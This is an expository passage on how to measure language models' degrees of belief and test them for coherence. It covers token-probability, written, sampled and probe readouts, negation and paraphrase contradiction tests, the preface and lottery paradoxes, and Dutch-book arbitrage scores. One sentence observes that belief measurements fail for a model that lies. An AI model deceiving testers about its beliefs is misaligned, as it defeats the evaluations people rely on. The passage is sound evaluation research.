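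The tester finds the credence in not-p by asking a new question, "Is it the case that not-p?". Suppose the model assents with probability 0.30 and dissents with probability 0.30. Its credence in not-p is then 0.30 / 0.60 = 0.5. Its credence in p was 0.75, so the two credences are incoherent because they sum to 1.25 instead of 1.

The definition allows this because each credence comes from its own question, and nothing forces the answers to match. Here the probability of assent to not-p is 0.30, while the probability of dissent from p is 0.15. Hofweber and colleagues think a rational believer ought to make these equal, but they deliberately leave that requirement out of the definition of credence. If they had instead defined the credence in not-p as 1 − cr(p), every model would pass the negation test automatically.

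Hofweber and colleagues treat hedges similarly. "I am sure that p" clearly expresses agreement, but it also describes the speaker's confidence. A thinker should say it only when their credence in p is high, and a tester may want to check whether a model does this. That test would be partly circular if such replies helped to determine the credence. They therefore suggest reading the sentence as "p, and I am quite sure of it" and counting only the first part as assent.

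Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, arrive at nearly the same formula but reject it, largely because of hedges. The formula leaves out replies like "triangle" because they express no attitude to p, but it also leaves out "probably" and "unlikely", which do. This can badly distort the result. If a model says "unlikely" with probability 0.97, "yes" with 0.02 and "no" with 0.01, the formula gives it a credence of about 0.67 in p, even though it nearly always calls p unlikely. But nobody has a principled way to include hedges, for example by combining a 70% probability of "yes" with a 12% probability of "probably".

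Keeling and Street also object that "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?" and "Is it true that Fincher directed Fight Club?" can produce different probabilities, and the formula gives no reason to prefer one wording. Both objections are serious for a definition of credence but matter less for a measurement, since a tester can report how much probability went to hedges and try several wordings. However, the formula doesn't work for a model that lies, because it relies on the model's answers to reveal what it believes.

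### Written probabilities

A tester can also ask the model to state how probable it thinks p is. Wagner and Abend prefer this method because the number is about the event itself, not the words used to report it. For example, a model can write "0.7" for the biased coin and still predict heads every time. The method also works for commercial models whose token probabilities are not public. Smolin and Wilder found that stated probabilities were relatively good measures of the degree of belief they inferred from a model's other answers, especially for the most capable models.

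The confidence levels that models state are often too high and too round. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) cites earlier work in which models mostly stated their confidence as a multiple of 5 between 80% and 100%. Rounding alone can break the laws of probability. If a model has a credence of one third in each of three mutually exclusive options and rounds to the nearest 0.05, it will report 0.35 for each, for a total of 1.05.

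*What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) found that models' written confidence was on average 25 to 60 percentage points higher than their token probabilities on the same questions. It was also 60 to 78 points above their accuracy, which made it less realistic than the token probabilities. After one rewording of the prompt, a small Mistral model wrote a readable confidence figure less than 5% of the time on three of the five datasets.

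### Repeated samples

The third method is to ask the same question many times, in separate sessions, and count the answers. If a model says yes in 75 of 100 runs, the tester records a credence of 0.75. When the reply is a single token, this share approaches the token's probability as the number of runs grows, so sampling can replace the first-token method when the probabilities are hidden. Sampling also works when the model reasons before answering, provided the tester can reliably sort the replies into yes and no.

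Keeling and Street point out that the share of yes answers depends on settings the user chooses. One is temperature, which controls how strongly the random draw favours likely tokens. Suppose the model's probabilities are 0.75 for "yes" and 0.25 for "no", odds of 3 to 1. A temperature of 0.5 squares the odds to 9 to 1, so the share rises to 0.90. Another setting, top-p, restricts the draw to the most probable tokens whose probabilities together reach a threshold. With a threshold of 0.7, only "yes" would remain, and the share would be 1. Keeling and Street recommend a temperature of 1 and no restriction on the tokens.

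These settings can also change a coherence score. In the earlier example, the credences of 0.75 in p and 0.5 in not-p summed to 1.25. If each reply is a single token, a temperature of 0.5 changes them to 0.90 and 0.5, which sum to 1.40. Chance also adds error. If a model's true shares were 0.75 and 0.25, the shares measured from 100 runs per question would typically sum to about 0.05 above or below 1.

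Even with ideal settings, the variation in a model's answers may not match its confidence. Someone who is 60% sure of rain and has to answer yes or no might say yes every time. Smolin and Wilder found that as the inferred degree of belief rose, weaker models changed their decisions gradually and noisily, while stronger ones came closer to switching at a fixed threshold. If yes-or-no answers work the same way, repeated sampling will make a capable model look certain when it is not.

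### Probes on internal activations

A probe turns a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a sentence, into a score for whether the sentence is true. Researchers usually train the probe on sentences they already know to be true or false. Using a probe avoids refusals and odd phrasings, but it requires access to the model's activations.

Keeling and Street accept that probes can predict truth better than chance, but conclude only that the activations carry information about truth. A probe could get the same result by detecting a desire that happened to correlate with truth. Even a belief-like state might not come in degrees, so the probe's score need not be a credence. In Herrmann and Levinstein's tests, probes failed on negated sentences, which shows that a probe can also learn something that fits its training sentences and little else.

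Some researchers train probes without using known answers by requiring the scores for a statement and its negation to sum to about 1. A negation test of such a probe gives little evidence about the model, because the researchers trained the probe to pass it.

### One set of weights, two scores

Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, measured how much the choice of readout matters while testing Jev, a "typed-decision" model that answers yes-or-no questions with a probability instead of text. For comparison, they tested the language model Qwen3.8-27B with two readouts, the first token and a written probability.

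Li and colleagues used 160 items, each with three possible labels of which exactly one applies. In 100 of them, the model had to say whether a hypothesis follows from a premise, conflicts with it, or does neither. The other 60 asked what conclusion medical research passages support. For each label X of each item, they asked the model whether the label is X and, separately, whether it is not X. This gave 480 pairs of probabilities, and the probabilities in each pair should sum to 1.

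| System and readout | Average distance of the sum from 1 | Average sum | Pairs with yes to both | Pairs with no to both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.064 | 1.05 | 31 | 1 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, first token | 0.293 | 0.74 | 4 | 196 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, written probability | 0.122 | 1.05 | 47 | 10 |

Both Qwen rows used the same weights and the same questions, apart from the instruction on how to answer, but the first-token readout gave more than twice the violation, and in the opposite direction. Because exactly one of three labels applies, coherent probabilities must average one third for "the label is X" and two thirds for "the label is not X". The first-token averages were about 0.24 and 0.50, both too low. The word "not" was not the main cause, since the average fell further, to about 0.43, when Li and colleagues replaced "not X" with "either Y or Z".

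The sum of the written probabilities differed from 1 by more than 0.1 in only 11.9% of pairs, compared with 19.0% for Jev, but those differences were much larger. The written probabilities were also very coarse, as 70% of the 960 answers were either 0.05 or 0.95.

Jev was not coherent either. When asked about the three labels separately, it gave probabilities that summed to 1.14 on average. When Li and colleagues asked it to choose among the labels in a single question, its probabilities summed to 1 because that format guarantees it. The probabilities for the same label differed by 0.09 on average between the two formats. The study covers one Qwen model with its step-by-step reasoning switched off, so the gap between readouts may differ in other models. But it shows that a coherence score describes a model together with a readout. For example, a report that Qwen3.8-27B violates the negation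 rule by 0.293 is incomplete unless it adds that the probabilities were read from the model's first token.

### Separating readout error from incoherence

A readout can also fail without any visible sign. Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, read credences from the first tokens of four small models in three formats: yes or no in Russian, true or false in English, and a numbered choice in Russian. As a safeguard, the study excluded cases where the recognised answers received less than half of the probability. Three failures got past it:

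- A Cyrillic letter that labelled one of the options was also the first token of the Russian word for "true". This reversed the answers, and Dragonevskiy had to discard the first run.
- A prompt template for a model's reasoning mode used up the position where the first answer token should have been.
- Answers in the numbered format had little correlation with those in the other two, and flipped when irrelevant text came first.

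The safeguard measured how much probability went to the expected tokens, but not whether those tokens meant what the tester thought. A negation test within one format can also miss a reversal, because credences of 0.8 in p and 0.2 in not-p still sum to 1 if they are read as 0.2 and 0.8. Dragonevskiy found the failures by comparing the same proposition across formats. But that comparison is also a coherence test, so a mismatch could come from the readout or from the model. Even the two remaining formats disagreed. A bettor could have guaranteed an average profit of 0.15 per unit staked against the smallest model by buying bets on a proposition at the lower price and selling them at the higher.

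Other checks help to tell the two apart. Questions with obvious answers would expose a reversed readout, because the model would appear to deny that Paris is in France. Reading some full replies shows whether the first token is the answer. Repeating identical questions measures noise. For Qwen's first-token readout, Li and colleagues estimated that noise alone would produce a violation of 0.006, compared with the observed 0.293. When they dropped every pair in which the expected answers received less than 0.8 of the probability, the violation barely changed, to 0.292.

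Another useful check is to reword the question without changing its meaning. Li and colleagues did not reword their basic questions, but they used two phrasings to say that a label does not apply. Jev's answers to the two phrasings differed by 0.060 on average, almost as much as its negation violation of 0.064, so some of its apparent incoherence may come from sensitivity to wording. For Qwen's first-token readout, the difference was 0.106, too small to explain most of its violation.

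A tester can also compare the readout with what the model does. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) asks a model for a probability and, in a separate session, for a decision about the same case. Suppose a model gives many patients a 30% chance of a disease, but orders more tests for those who turn out to have it than for those who don't. Its decisions must use information that the stated 30% leaves out, so that number cannot be the whole belief it acts on.

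A violation that remains after these checks in one readout but not another is weak evidence of incoherent beliefs, but it can still matter in practice. A program that flags claims according to Qwen's first-token probabilities would often treat both a statement and its negation as false, even if the model's written probabilities for the pair summed to 1.

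## Testing yes-or-no beliefs for contradiction

To look for contradictions among a model's full beliefs, a tester starts with a base question, such as "Is an eagle a bird?", and writes a second question whose right answer has a known logical relation to the first. The tester asks the two questions in separate sessions and then applies a rule for which pairs of answers conflict. The rule depends on the relation:

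| Second question | Relation to "Is an eagle a bird?" | Conflicting answers (first, second) |
|---|---|---|
| Is an eagle a type of bird? | Paraphrase | yes, no; no, yes |
| Is it false that an eagle is a bird? | Negation | yes, yes; no, no |
| Is an eagle an animal? | Entailment | yes, no |
| Is an eagle a fish? | Exclusion | yes, yes |

An entailment runs in one direction, so a model that denies that eagles are birds can consistently say either yes or no when asked whether eagles are animals. The last two rows also rely on the background claims that all birds are animals and that no bird is a fish. A model that rejected those claims would be mistaken but not inconsistent.

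Testers can close this gap by putting the background claim into the question. In *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, Gu and Chen (2026) do this in two ways. In one version, they tell the model that if it is raining, the ground is wet. In another, they give the contrapositive, that if the ground is not wet, it is not raining. Both versions add that it is raining and ask whether the ground is wet. The two conditionals are logically equivalent, so the answer should be yes both times.

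Separate sessions matter because a model's answers tend to agree with any earlier answers included in the prompt. In *BeliefBank*, Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2021) give the example of a model that answered yes when asked whether a swallow has gills, but no when the prompt included its earlier answer that a swallow is not a fish. Including earlier answers can improve later ones, but it also hides the contradictions the tester is looking for.

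Answering "no" to both a sentence and its negation is contradictory only if "no" means "that is false", and sometimes it is reasonable to reject both. If half the windows in a house are open, many people would hesitate to call either "the windows are open" or "the windows are not open" true. *Neither True nor False* (2026) tests models on plural sentences of this kind. With one of its prompts, Llama 3.1 8B avoided calling either sentence true in 92% of cases. A tester who scored every double rejection as a contradiction would have counted all of these cases.

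Written answers raise a further problem because two different answers can both be right. One may give a person's birthplace as Paris and another as France. *Beyond Correctness* (2026), which scores single responses from models that handle images as well as text, counts two passages as contradictory only if they cannot both be true and they concern the same thing under the same conditions, at the same time and in the same units. The response must also not have withdrawn either passage.

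### Consistent answers and correct answers

*Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (Elazar, Kassner and colleagues, 2021) reports an early large test in which models filled the blank in sentences such as "Seinfeld originally aired on ___" and "Seinfeld premiered on ___". The models, which included several versions of BERT and RoBERTa, were forerunners of today's chatbots. For comparison, the researchers also scored a rule that ignores the subject and always gives the most common answer for that type of question.

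| System | Correct on the original wording | Pairs of paraphrases with the same answer | Correct on every wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 48.1% | 61.1% | 29.5% |
| RoBERTa-base | 39.0% | 52.1% | 16.4% |
| Always the most common answer | 23.1% | 100% | 23.1% |

The fixed rule is perfectly consistent but usually wrong. RoBERTa-base is right more often than the rule, but its answers vary so much with the wording that it does worse on the strictest measure. Still, knowledge and consistency were somewhat related. BERT-large gave matching answers to 65.2% of pairs when at least one wording produced the right answer, and to 48.1% when none did.

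Kassner and colleagues extended the approach to entailment and exclusion, with 2,612 rules about animals and plants. They call a rule applicable if the model accepts its condition, and define consistency as:

consistency = 1 − (violated rules / applicable rules)

Their model's answers were about 72% consistent. It labeled nearly every true statement as true, but also many absurd ones, including that a poodle is a bathroom. The researchers then added a program that flips answers when that removes enough violations. Consistency rose to 96%, and a standard measure of accuracy rose from 69 to 86. But to make the answers more consistent, the program also flipped the model's correct answer that a rat is not a cat, because the model had labeled as true that rats catch mice and have tails, and several weak rules linked those traits to cats.

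Asher and Bhar (2024), in *Strong hallucinations from negation and how to fix them*, argue that language models must mishandle negation because they assign probabilities to strings of text. A model divides a total probability of 1 among all possible continuations. "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" are only two of these, so their probabilities sum to less than 1 if any other continuation has nonzero probability. The problem is even worse for logical truths, because there are infinitely many of them and each should have probability 1.

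The proof gives a good reason not to treat the probability of a sentence as a credence in the claim it expresses. It is less of a problem for tests that ask two separate questions, because "yes" and "no" share a total probability of 1 after each question. The proof does not rule out a model answering "yes" to the first and "no" to the second.

### Equivalent questions with different answers

Gu and Chen wrote 350 families of questions, each with a base question and four reformulations. The models could answer yes, no or "Cannot be determined". OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini answered 98.9% of the base questions correctly, but it answered all five versions correctly in only 60.3% of families. It answered both the base question and its passive-voice version correctly in 98.7% of cases. For the base question and its contrapositive, the figure was 72.4%.

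The larger GPT-5.4 did better, with 86.6% of families fully correct, but its results varied by type of question:

| Type of question | GPT-5.4, no reasoning | GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort |
|---|---|---|
| Nested negation | 50% | 94% |
| Conditional fallacies | 84% | 98% |
| Propositional logic | 86% | 100% |
| Quantifiers ("all", "some") | 92% | 20% |

Some questions in the nested-negation families put three negations in front of "cats are mammals". GPT-5.4 seems to have lost track of the negations and probably did not doubt that cats are mammals, since it got most of these families right once it could reason before answering. This kind of contradiction comes from misreading the question, so a tester who wants to know about the model's beliefs should keep the wording simple.

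The collapse on quantifiers is harder to interpret, because Gu and Chen count a family as consistent only if all five answers are correct. A model that gave the same wrong answer to five equivalent questions would fail without contradicting itself. With high reasoning effort, GPT-5.4 answered "Cannot be determined" to 119 of the 250 quantifier questions, and was wrong every time. If it gave that answer to every question in a family, it was overcautious but consistent on that family.

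The counts rule that out. GPT-5.4 gave this answer to 38 of the 50 double-negation questions, 26 of the quantifier rewrites, 26 of the negated questions, 24 of the base questions and only 5 of the questions in the remaining version. So in at least 33 families, it labeled one version as having no determinable answer but gave a definite answer to another version with the same logical content. Most of the 40 failed families therefore contain an inconsistency as well as an error.

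### Models that favour yes or no

Some contradictions arise because a model tends to give the same answer whatever the question. In *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026) tested 29 models on inferences with words such as "probably", "might" and "must", with step-by-step reasoning switched off or minimised where possible. They scored each model by its accuracy on questions whose right answer is yes or its accuracy on questions whose right answer is no, whichever was lower. A model that always says yes scores 0, and random guessing scores 0.5. Only 9 models scored above 0.5.

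A model that always says yes passes every paraphrase test and fails every negation test. Neither result shows much about what the model believes, though a tester who used only negations might conclude that it had thousands of contradictory beliefs.

The form of the negation also matters. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right 78.5% of the time when the question used "incorrect" or "invalid", but only 17.5% of the time when it used "not correct" or "not valid". Hasan and colleagues point out that "Is it not correct that…?" can sound like a request for agreement. A yes may then mean that the claim is correct, but the scoring rule counts it as saying the claim is incorrect. At least part of the drop may therefore come from testers misreading the answers.

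Saying no too often causes a different problem. In *Coherence Under Commitment*, Mohammad and Hasan (2026) used 204 logic problems, each with premises that prove a conclusion, refute it or leave it open. The data set supplies a verified negation of each conclusion. The researchers asked separately whether the conclusion follows from the premises and whether its negation does. For each question, they took the probability of "yes" relative to "no", then added the two probabilities to measure commitment. A sum above 1 counts as a violation, because consistent premises cannot prove both a claim and its negation.

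Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, had an average violation of 0.025, the lowest of the four models in the main test. But its average commitment was also low, at 0.115, so it nearly always said that neither the conclusion nor its negation follows. By the researchers' criteria, it chose one or the other in just 7.4% of the problems. TinyLlama did so in 79.4%, but its average commitment was 1.698 and it violated the rule on every problem. Ranking the models by violations alone would put Qwen2.5-3B first, although its overall accuracy was just 38%.

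Qwen2.5-3B did answer the questions, although Mohammad and Hasan describe it as abstaining. Answering that neither the conclusion nor its negation follows is a claim that the premises leave the conclusion open, which is correct for 62 of the 204 problems and false for the other 142. More commitment isn't always better, since a perfect reasoner would have a commitment of 1 on those 142 problems and 0 on the rest, for an average of about 0.70. Qwen2.5-1.5B came close to this average, at 0.674, yet it had violations on 46% of problems. The commitment score can help detect a model that answers no to every question, but it has to be compared with the right answers.

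### What happens inside a model when a question contains "not"

Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, asked eight models pairs of questions that call for a name or a word instead of yes or no, such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and "What is not the capital of Spain?" When a model answered the first question correctly, it repeated that answer to the second in 37% to 71% of cases. The rate was 52% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and 40% for Claude Sonnet 5. When models changed their answer, they usually chose something of the right kind, such as another city.

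The model repeated its original answer more often when it was more confident in that answer. We would expect the opposite if the repetition came from divided beliefs about Spain, since a model that is sure Madrid is the capital should be best at naming a city that isn't.

The researchers looked for the cause inside four open models, mainly Gemma 3 12B. They found that "not" shifts the model's activations at the end of the prompt in a similar direction whatever the question is about. When they subtracted this shift, the model returned to its original answer in up to 48.6% of cases. The shift affects later stages of the computation. Some attention heads, which carry information between tokens, draw less on words such as "Spain" that lead to the original answer. Other heads keep the answer within the right category. Some neurons then raise the probability of a favourite alternative, such as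 Paris.

The model seems to favour much the same answer whichever one it has to avoid, so it is especially likely to fail when the answer it favours is the excluded one. According to the psychological research that Yoon and colleagues cite, people first think of the original meaning and then use it to work out what to exclude.

In failed cases, the same mechanism was active but weaker. One attention head's attention to the words that lead to the original answer fell from 36% to 9% when the model avoided that answer, but only from 38% to 17% when the model repeated it. Yoon and colleagues conclude that the model doesn't suppress the original answer strongly enough. However, removing what the selected heads drew from those words changed only 5% of the repeated answers, while doubling the effect of negation on the selected neurons changed 41%. Weak support for an alternative answer may therefore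 matter more than weak suppression of the original.

Answering "Madrid" to both questions is therefore poor evidence of contradictory beliefs, because the model can have one stable belief about the capital and still fail to apply "not" to it. But difficulty with negation words does not explain every mismatch. *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?* (2026) found that, for every model it tested, answers to a claim and its complement disagreed more than answers to paraphrases did, and mismatches remained when the complement contained no negation.

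### The preface and the lottery

A model that really believes both a claim and its negation must give up at least one of those beliefs. It is less obvious that a large set of beliefs must be free of contradiction. In the preface paradox, an author believes every claim in a book but also believes that the book contains a mistake. The author seems sensible, even though these beliefs are inconsistent. If the book makes 100 independent claims and the author has credence 0.99 in each, the probability that all of them are true is about 0.37, and the probability that at least one is wrong is about 0.63.

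The author could restore consistency by dropping any one of the 101 beliefs, but has no good reason to pick one claim over another. Dropping the statement about mistakes would mean giving up the belief that best accounts for human error.

The figure of 0.37 assumes that the claims are independent. If the author's mistakes tend to occur together, for instance because many of the claims rely on one unreliable source, the probability that all 100 are true could be as high as 0.99. A language model's mistakes may also occur together, since one bad stretch of training text could cause many related errors. But the expected number of errors is the same whether or not the claims are independent. If a model asserts 5,000 facts, each with a 0.99 probability of being true, the expected number of false ones is 50.

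The ten-ticket lottery from the discussion of accuracy is a small version of Henry Kyburg's 1961 lottery paradox, in which contradictory beliefs arise without any human error. In a fair lottery with 1,000 tickets, each ticket has a 0.999 probability of losing. That seems high enough to believe of each ticket that it will lose, but one ticket must win. *Probabilistic Acceptance* (2013) explains that requiring a higher probability does not help, because the same problem arises in a larger lottery.

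A yes-or-no test can create this problem for a model. If the model has to answer yes or no to "Will ticket 1 lose?", yes is the better answer, and the same goes for the other 999 tickets. The model should also say yes when asked whether some ticket will win. Each answer is sensible, but together they are contradictory. In their benchmark, Hasan and colleagues score a related inference, from "probably p" and "probably q" to "probably both", as a fallacy. For example, if two independent events each have a probability of 0.6, the probability that both happen is only 0.36.

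### Scoring a model that asserts thousands of facts

One response is to keep the consistency norm and not believe that any particular ticket will lose. The philosopher Keith Lehrer proposed accepting a highly probable statement only if it is more probable than every competing statement, which rules out believing that any particular ticket in a fair lottery will lose. But if the tickets had slightly different chances, the rule would allow the belief that the ticket least likely to win will lose and forbid the same belief about the second least likely, even though their chances are almost equal.

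Under a related principle, collective defeat, no belief in a conflicting set is justified when nothing favours one over another. *Limitations of Skeptical Default Reasoning* (2013) objects that, in the preface case, the author would then have no justified belief in any of the book's claims. John Pollock tried to distinguish the lottery from the preface case by arguing that learning that one ticket has lost makes each of the others more likely to win, whereas learning that one claim in a book is true does not make the others more likely to be false. *Probabilistic Acceptance* replies that many real lotteries have independent tickets and still produce the paradox.

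Full consistency would be a bad target for a language model, because the model could meet it by withdrawing thousands of well-supported answers or by denying that any of its answers are wrong. If two models gave the same 5,000 answers and only one stated that some were probably mistaken, a consistency test of the whole set could fail only the more honest model.

A second response drops the norm for large sets but keeps it for small ones. In *Logical questions behind the lottery and preface paradoxes* (2012), David Makinson, who introduced the preface paradox in 1965, accepts that inconsistent beliefs can be rational and looks for criteria for when someone may reasonably keep them. He also treats joining many conclusions into one as unreliable, and suggests restoring it only as a "lossy" rule. This advice is useful to anyone who builds on a model's answers, because a program that needs 100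 independent answers to all be right, each with a probability of 0.99, will succeed only about 37% of the time.

On this view, a tester should report how often a model contradicts itself in pairs or small groups of answers, not whether all its answers are consistent together. The families in Gu and Chen's benchmark remain a fair test. The preface author has an excuse for inconsistency because 100 independent claims give 100 separate chances of error. A model answering five versions of one question has no such excuse, since the right answer to any of them settles the other four. The line between small and large sets is less clear, and some sets are inconsistent even though every pair within them is consistent.

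Easwaran's *Dr. Truthlove* (2016) offers a way to draw that line by weakening the norm. As in the accuracy argument, a set of beliefs is defective only if some alternative is sure to score better. In that argument, a true belief scored 1, a false one −3 and suspending judgement 0. If n beliefs cannot all be true, their best possible score is (n − 1) − 3, or n − 4. For two or three beliefs, this is negative, so suspending judgement on all of them is sure to do better. With five or more, the score can be positive, and the beliefs may be worth keeping.

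With these scores, a belief has a positive expected value when its probability is above 0.75. Each of the author's 100 claims is well above that threshold, but "at least one of these is wrong" has a probability of only 0.63, so the author should suspend judgement about it. Once the book has 138 claims, that probability exceeds 0.75, and the author should believe every claim and also believe that at least one is wrong, even though these beliefs are inconsistent.

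To apply this to a model, a tester has to decide how heavily to penalize a false answer. With a penalty of 3 points, any contradiction among two or three answers counts as a fault, while larger sets need a closer look. With a penalty of 99 points, every inconsistent set of fewer than 100 answers is sure to lose points overall. A model that gives medical advice could reasonably face a stricter test than one that answers trivia questions.

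The most radical response is to stop requiring consistency of full beliefs and apply logic to credences instead. A review of David Christensen's *Putting Logic in its Place* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes how he uses both paradoxes against "deductive cogency", the requirement that full beliefs be consistent and include whatever follows from them. Christensen holds that logic still constrains rational thinkers, but through the laws of probability. The preface author's credences obey those laws, so his view needs no exception for that case.

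A tester who takes this view would ask the model for a probability for each of its thousands of facts and would not penalise it for expecting some errors. Contradictory pairs would still count against it, because if a yes means a credence above 0.5, a model that answers yes to both a claim and its negation has credences that sum to more than 1.

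## Testing degrees of belief against the laws of probability

Unlike full beliefs, credences can allow for some errors without becoming incoherent, so a tester can require all of a model's probabilities to jointly obey the laws of probability. Most tests check one law at a time on a small group of questions, but a theorem from the 1930s lets testers check everything the laws imply for a whole set of answers.

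### Ten rules for related forecasts

In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka and colleagues tested language models' forecasts against ten rules. In the table, cr(q given p) is the credence in q on the supposition that p is true.

| Check | What the credences must satisfy |
|---|---|
| Negation | cr(p) + cr(not-p) = 1 |
| Paraphrase | cr(p) = cr(q), if p and q are equivalent |
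| Consequence | cr(p) ≤ cr(q), if p implies q |
| And | cr(p and q) is at most the smaller of cr(p) and cr(q), and at least cr(p) + cr(q) − 1 |
| Or | cr(p or q) is at least the larger of cr(p) and cr(q), and at most cr(p) + cr(q) |
| And-or | cr(p) + cr(q) = cr(p and q) + cr(p or q) |
| But | cr(p or q) = cr(p) + cr(q and not-p) |
| Conditional | cr(p) × cr(q given p) = cr(p and q) |
| Chained conditional | cr(p) × cr(q given p) × cr(r given p and q) = cr(p and q and r) |
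| Expected evidence | cr(p) = cr(p given q) × cr(q) + cr(p given not-q) × (1 − cr(q)) |

The expected evidence rule is a form of the law of total probability. Suppose a forecaster gives a bill a 70% chance of passing if the governing party wins the next election and a 20% chance if it loses, and gives the party a 50% chance of winning. The bill's overall chance must then be 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.45, or 45%. If the forecaster instead says 40%, at least one of the four numbers has to change for the forecasts to be coherent.

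Paleka and colleagues took their base questions from forecasting sites and news articles, and used OpenAI's GPT-4o to write the negations, conjunctions and conditional versions. A language model also rated how relevant the paired questions were to each other, to avoid odd pairings such as the value of SpaceX given growth in Sri Lanka's rice production. The forecaster then answered each question separately.

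### Putting a number on a violation

A forecaster's answers vary from run to run, so no forecaster satisfies these equations perfectly, and a tester has to decide how large a violation matters. Paleka and colleagues measure a violation by the profit that a trader could guarantee in a market that opens at the forecaster's probabilities and whose prices move as people trade. A trader who moves the price of a claim from x to y earns log y − log x if the claim is true, and log(1 − y) − log(1 − x) if it is false.

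Suppose the forecaster has credence a in p and credence b in not-p. The trader moves the two prices to y and 1 − y, which are coherent, and earns:

- 2 log y − log a − log(1 − b), if p is true
- 2 log(1 − y) − log(1 − a) − log b, if p is false

Raising y helps if p is true and hurts if p is false, so the trader guarantees the most by choosing the y that makes the two amounts equal. Solving for y and substituting it back gives the guaranteed profit:

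V = −2 log( √(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b) )

If the credences are coherent, then b = 1 − a, the expression in the outer brackets is a + (1 − a) = 1, and the profit is zero. With credences of 0.5 and 0.6, the trader moves the prices to about 0.45 and 0.55 and gains about 0.01 whatever happens. Paleka and colleagues use this profit as their threshold and compare it to giving the two main American parties a combined 110% chance of winning the presidency. Credences of 0.5 and 0.51 give a profit of only 0.0001, so they easily pass.

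Because of the logarithm, an error of a given size counts for more when the event is unlikely. Credences of 0.89 in p and 0.01 in not-p also miss a total of 1 by 0.10, but they yield a profit of about 0.057. A credence of 0.89 in p implies 0.11 in not-p, eleven times the stated 0.01.

As a second measure, Paleka and colleagues compare each violation with sampling error. They imagine a forecaster who runs a good simulation of the world 400 times and reports how often each event occurs. A set of answers fails if its violation is larger than 99% of those this forecaster would produce. For negation, this gives nearly the same threshold as the first measure, since probabilities of 0.5 for an event and 0.59 for its negation just pass.

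OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, exceeded the profit threshold on 58% of the negation pairs from forecasting sites, 56% of the paraphrases and 24% of the conjunctions. The conjunction rule is easier to satisfy because it allows a range of values, whereas the negation rule requires an exact one. The lower rate for conjunctions therefore does not mean that the model is better at reasoning with "and" than with "not".

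Extreme answers can also make a model look more coherent than it is. Li and colleagues point out that when a system's answers lie near 0 or 1, a pair's total has little room to differ from 1. They therefore repeated their comparison of Jev with Qwen3.8-27B on pairs where the two systems gave the original statement similar probabilities. Jev still had an advantage over the first-token readout.

The score also depends on which checks are used. A forecaster who answers 50% to every question passes seven of the ten, failing only "but" and the two conditional rules. This forecaster would get a perfect score on a test that used only those seven checks, even without reading the questions.

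### De Finetti's theorem

A complete test must cover every rule that the laws of probability imply for the questions asked. Bruno de Finetti's 1937 theorem covers them all by turning the rules into bets at fixed prices. A bet with stake b on an event with stated probability p costs b × p and pays b if the event happens. A negative stake is a bet against the event. A Dutch book is a set of such bets that earns the bettor a profit in every possible outcome.

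The theorem applies to any finite collection of events whose logical relations are known. It states that there is no Dutch book against the probabilities assigned to those events if and only if a single probability distribution over the possible outcomes gives all of those probabilities.

It is easy to prove that no Dutch book exists if some distribution fits all the stated probabilities. Under that distribution, every bet priced at those probabilities has an average profit of zero, and so does every combination of such bets. A combination that won in every outcome would have a positive average profit, so none exists. The converse, that a Dutch book exists whenever no distribution fits, is harder to prove.

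To turn the theorem into a score, a tester has to limit the bets, because doubling every stake doubles the profit. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) uses Dutch books only for a yes-or-no verdict for this reason. Andrews instead caps the total amount staked at 1. The arbitrage profit is then the largest value of

min over outcomes j of Σᵢ bᵢ (Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ), subject to Σᵢ |bᵢ| ≤ 1

Here pᵢ is the stated probability of event i, bᵢ is the stake on it, and Mᵢⱼ is 1 if event i happens in outcome j and 0 if it doesn't. The sum is the bettor's profit in outcome j, and the minimum is the profit in the worst outcome. The bettor chooses the stakes that maximize this worst-case profit.

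If the credences are 0.75 in a claim and 0.30 in its negation, the bettor's best stakes are −0.5 on each. The bettor collects 0.5 × (0.75 + 0.30) = 0.525 and pays out 0.5 whichever of the two is true, for a profit of 0.025.

The problem is a linear program, meaning that its quantities are sums of the stakes multiplied by fixed numbers. Standard software solves such programs quickly unless there are too many outcomes. Thirty logically unrelated yes-or-no events have 2³⁰ possible combinations, more than a billion. Dragonevskiy notes that checking full coherence is NP-complete in general, so nobody knows a method that is fast for every large set of propositions. Testers can avoid this difficulty by choosing events that divide up a small number of outcomes.

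### Profit as distance from coherence

The arbitrage profit has a second meaning that involves no money. It equals the distance from the stated probabilities to the nearest coherent ones, where distance is the largest change to any single probability. Andrews and Sarkar prove this in an appendix, and the argument is easiest to follow as a game:

1. The bettor chooses the stakes, and an opponent then picks the outcome that is worst for the bettor.
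2. We can let the opponent pick a probability distribution over outcomes instead, with the bettor receiving the average profit. This doesn't help the opponent, because an average is never lower than the worst case.
3. Any such distribution gives each event i a coherent probability qᵢ, and the bettor's average profit is Σᵢ bᵢ (qᵢ − pᵢ).
4. By the minimax theorem, a standard result about games of this kind, the bettor's guaranteed profit is the same if the opponent has to choose first.
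5. Once the opponent has announced the qᵢ, the bettor does best to put the whole stake on the event with the biggest gap between qᵢ and pᵢ, and earns exactly that gap.
6. The opponent therefore chooses the coherent probabilities that make the biggest gap as small as possible.

So the arbitrage profit is the smallest d such that changing each probability by at most d can make the whole set coherent. In the negation example, changing 0.75 to 0.725 and 0.30 to 0.275 restores coherence, and each change is 0.025. The argument also proves the missing half of de Finetti's theorem. If there is no Dutch book, the profit is zero, so no probability has to change and the set is already coherent. Dragonevskiy gives a similar short proof and traces the result to Schervish and colleagues (2002) and De Bona and Finger (2015).

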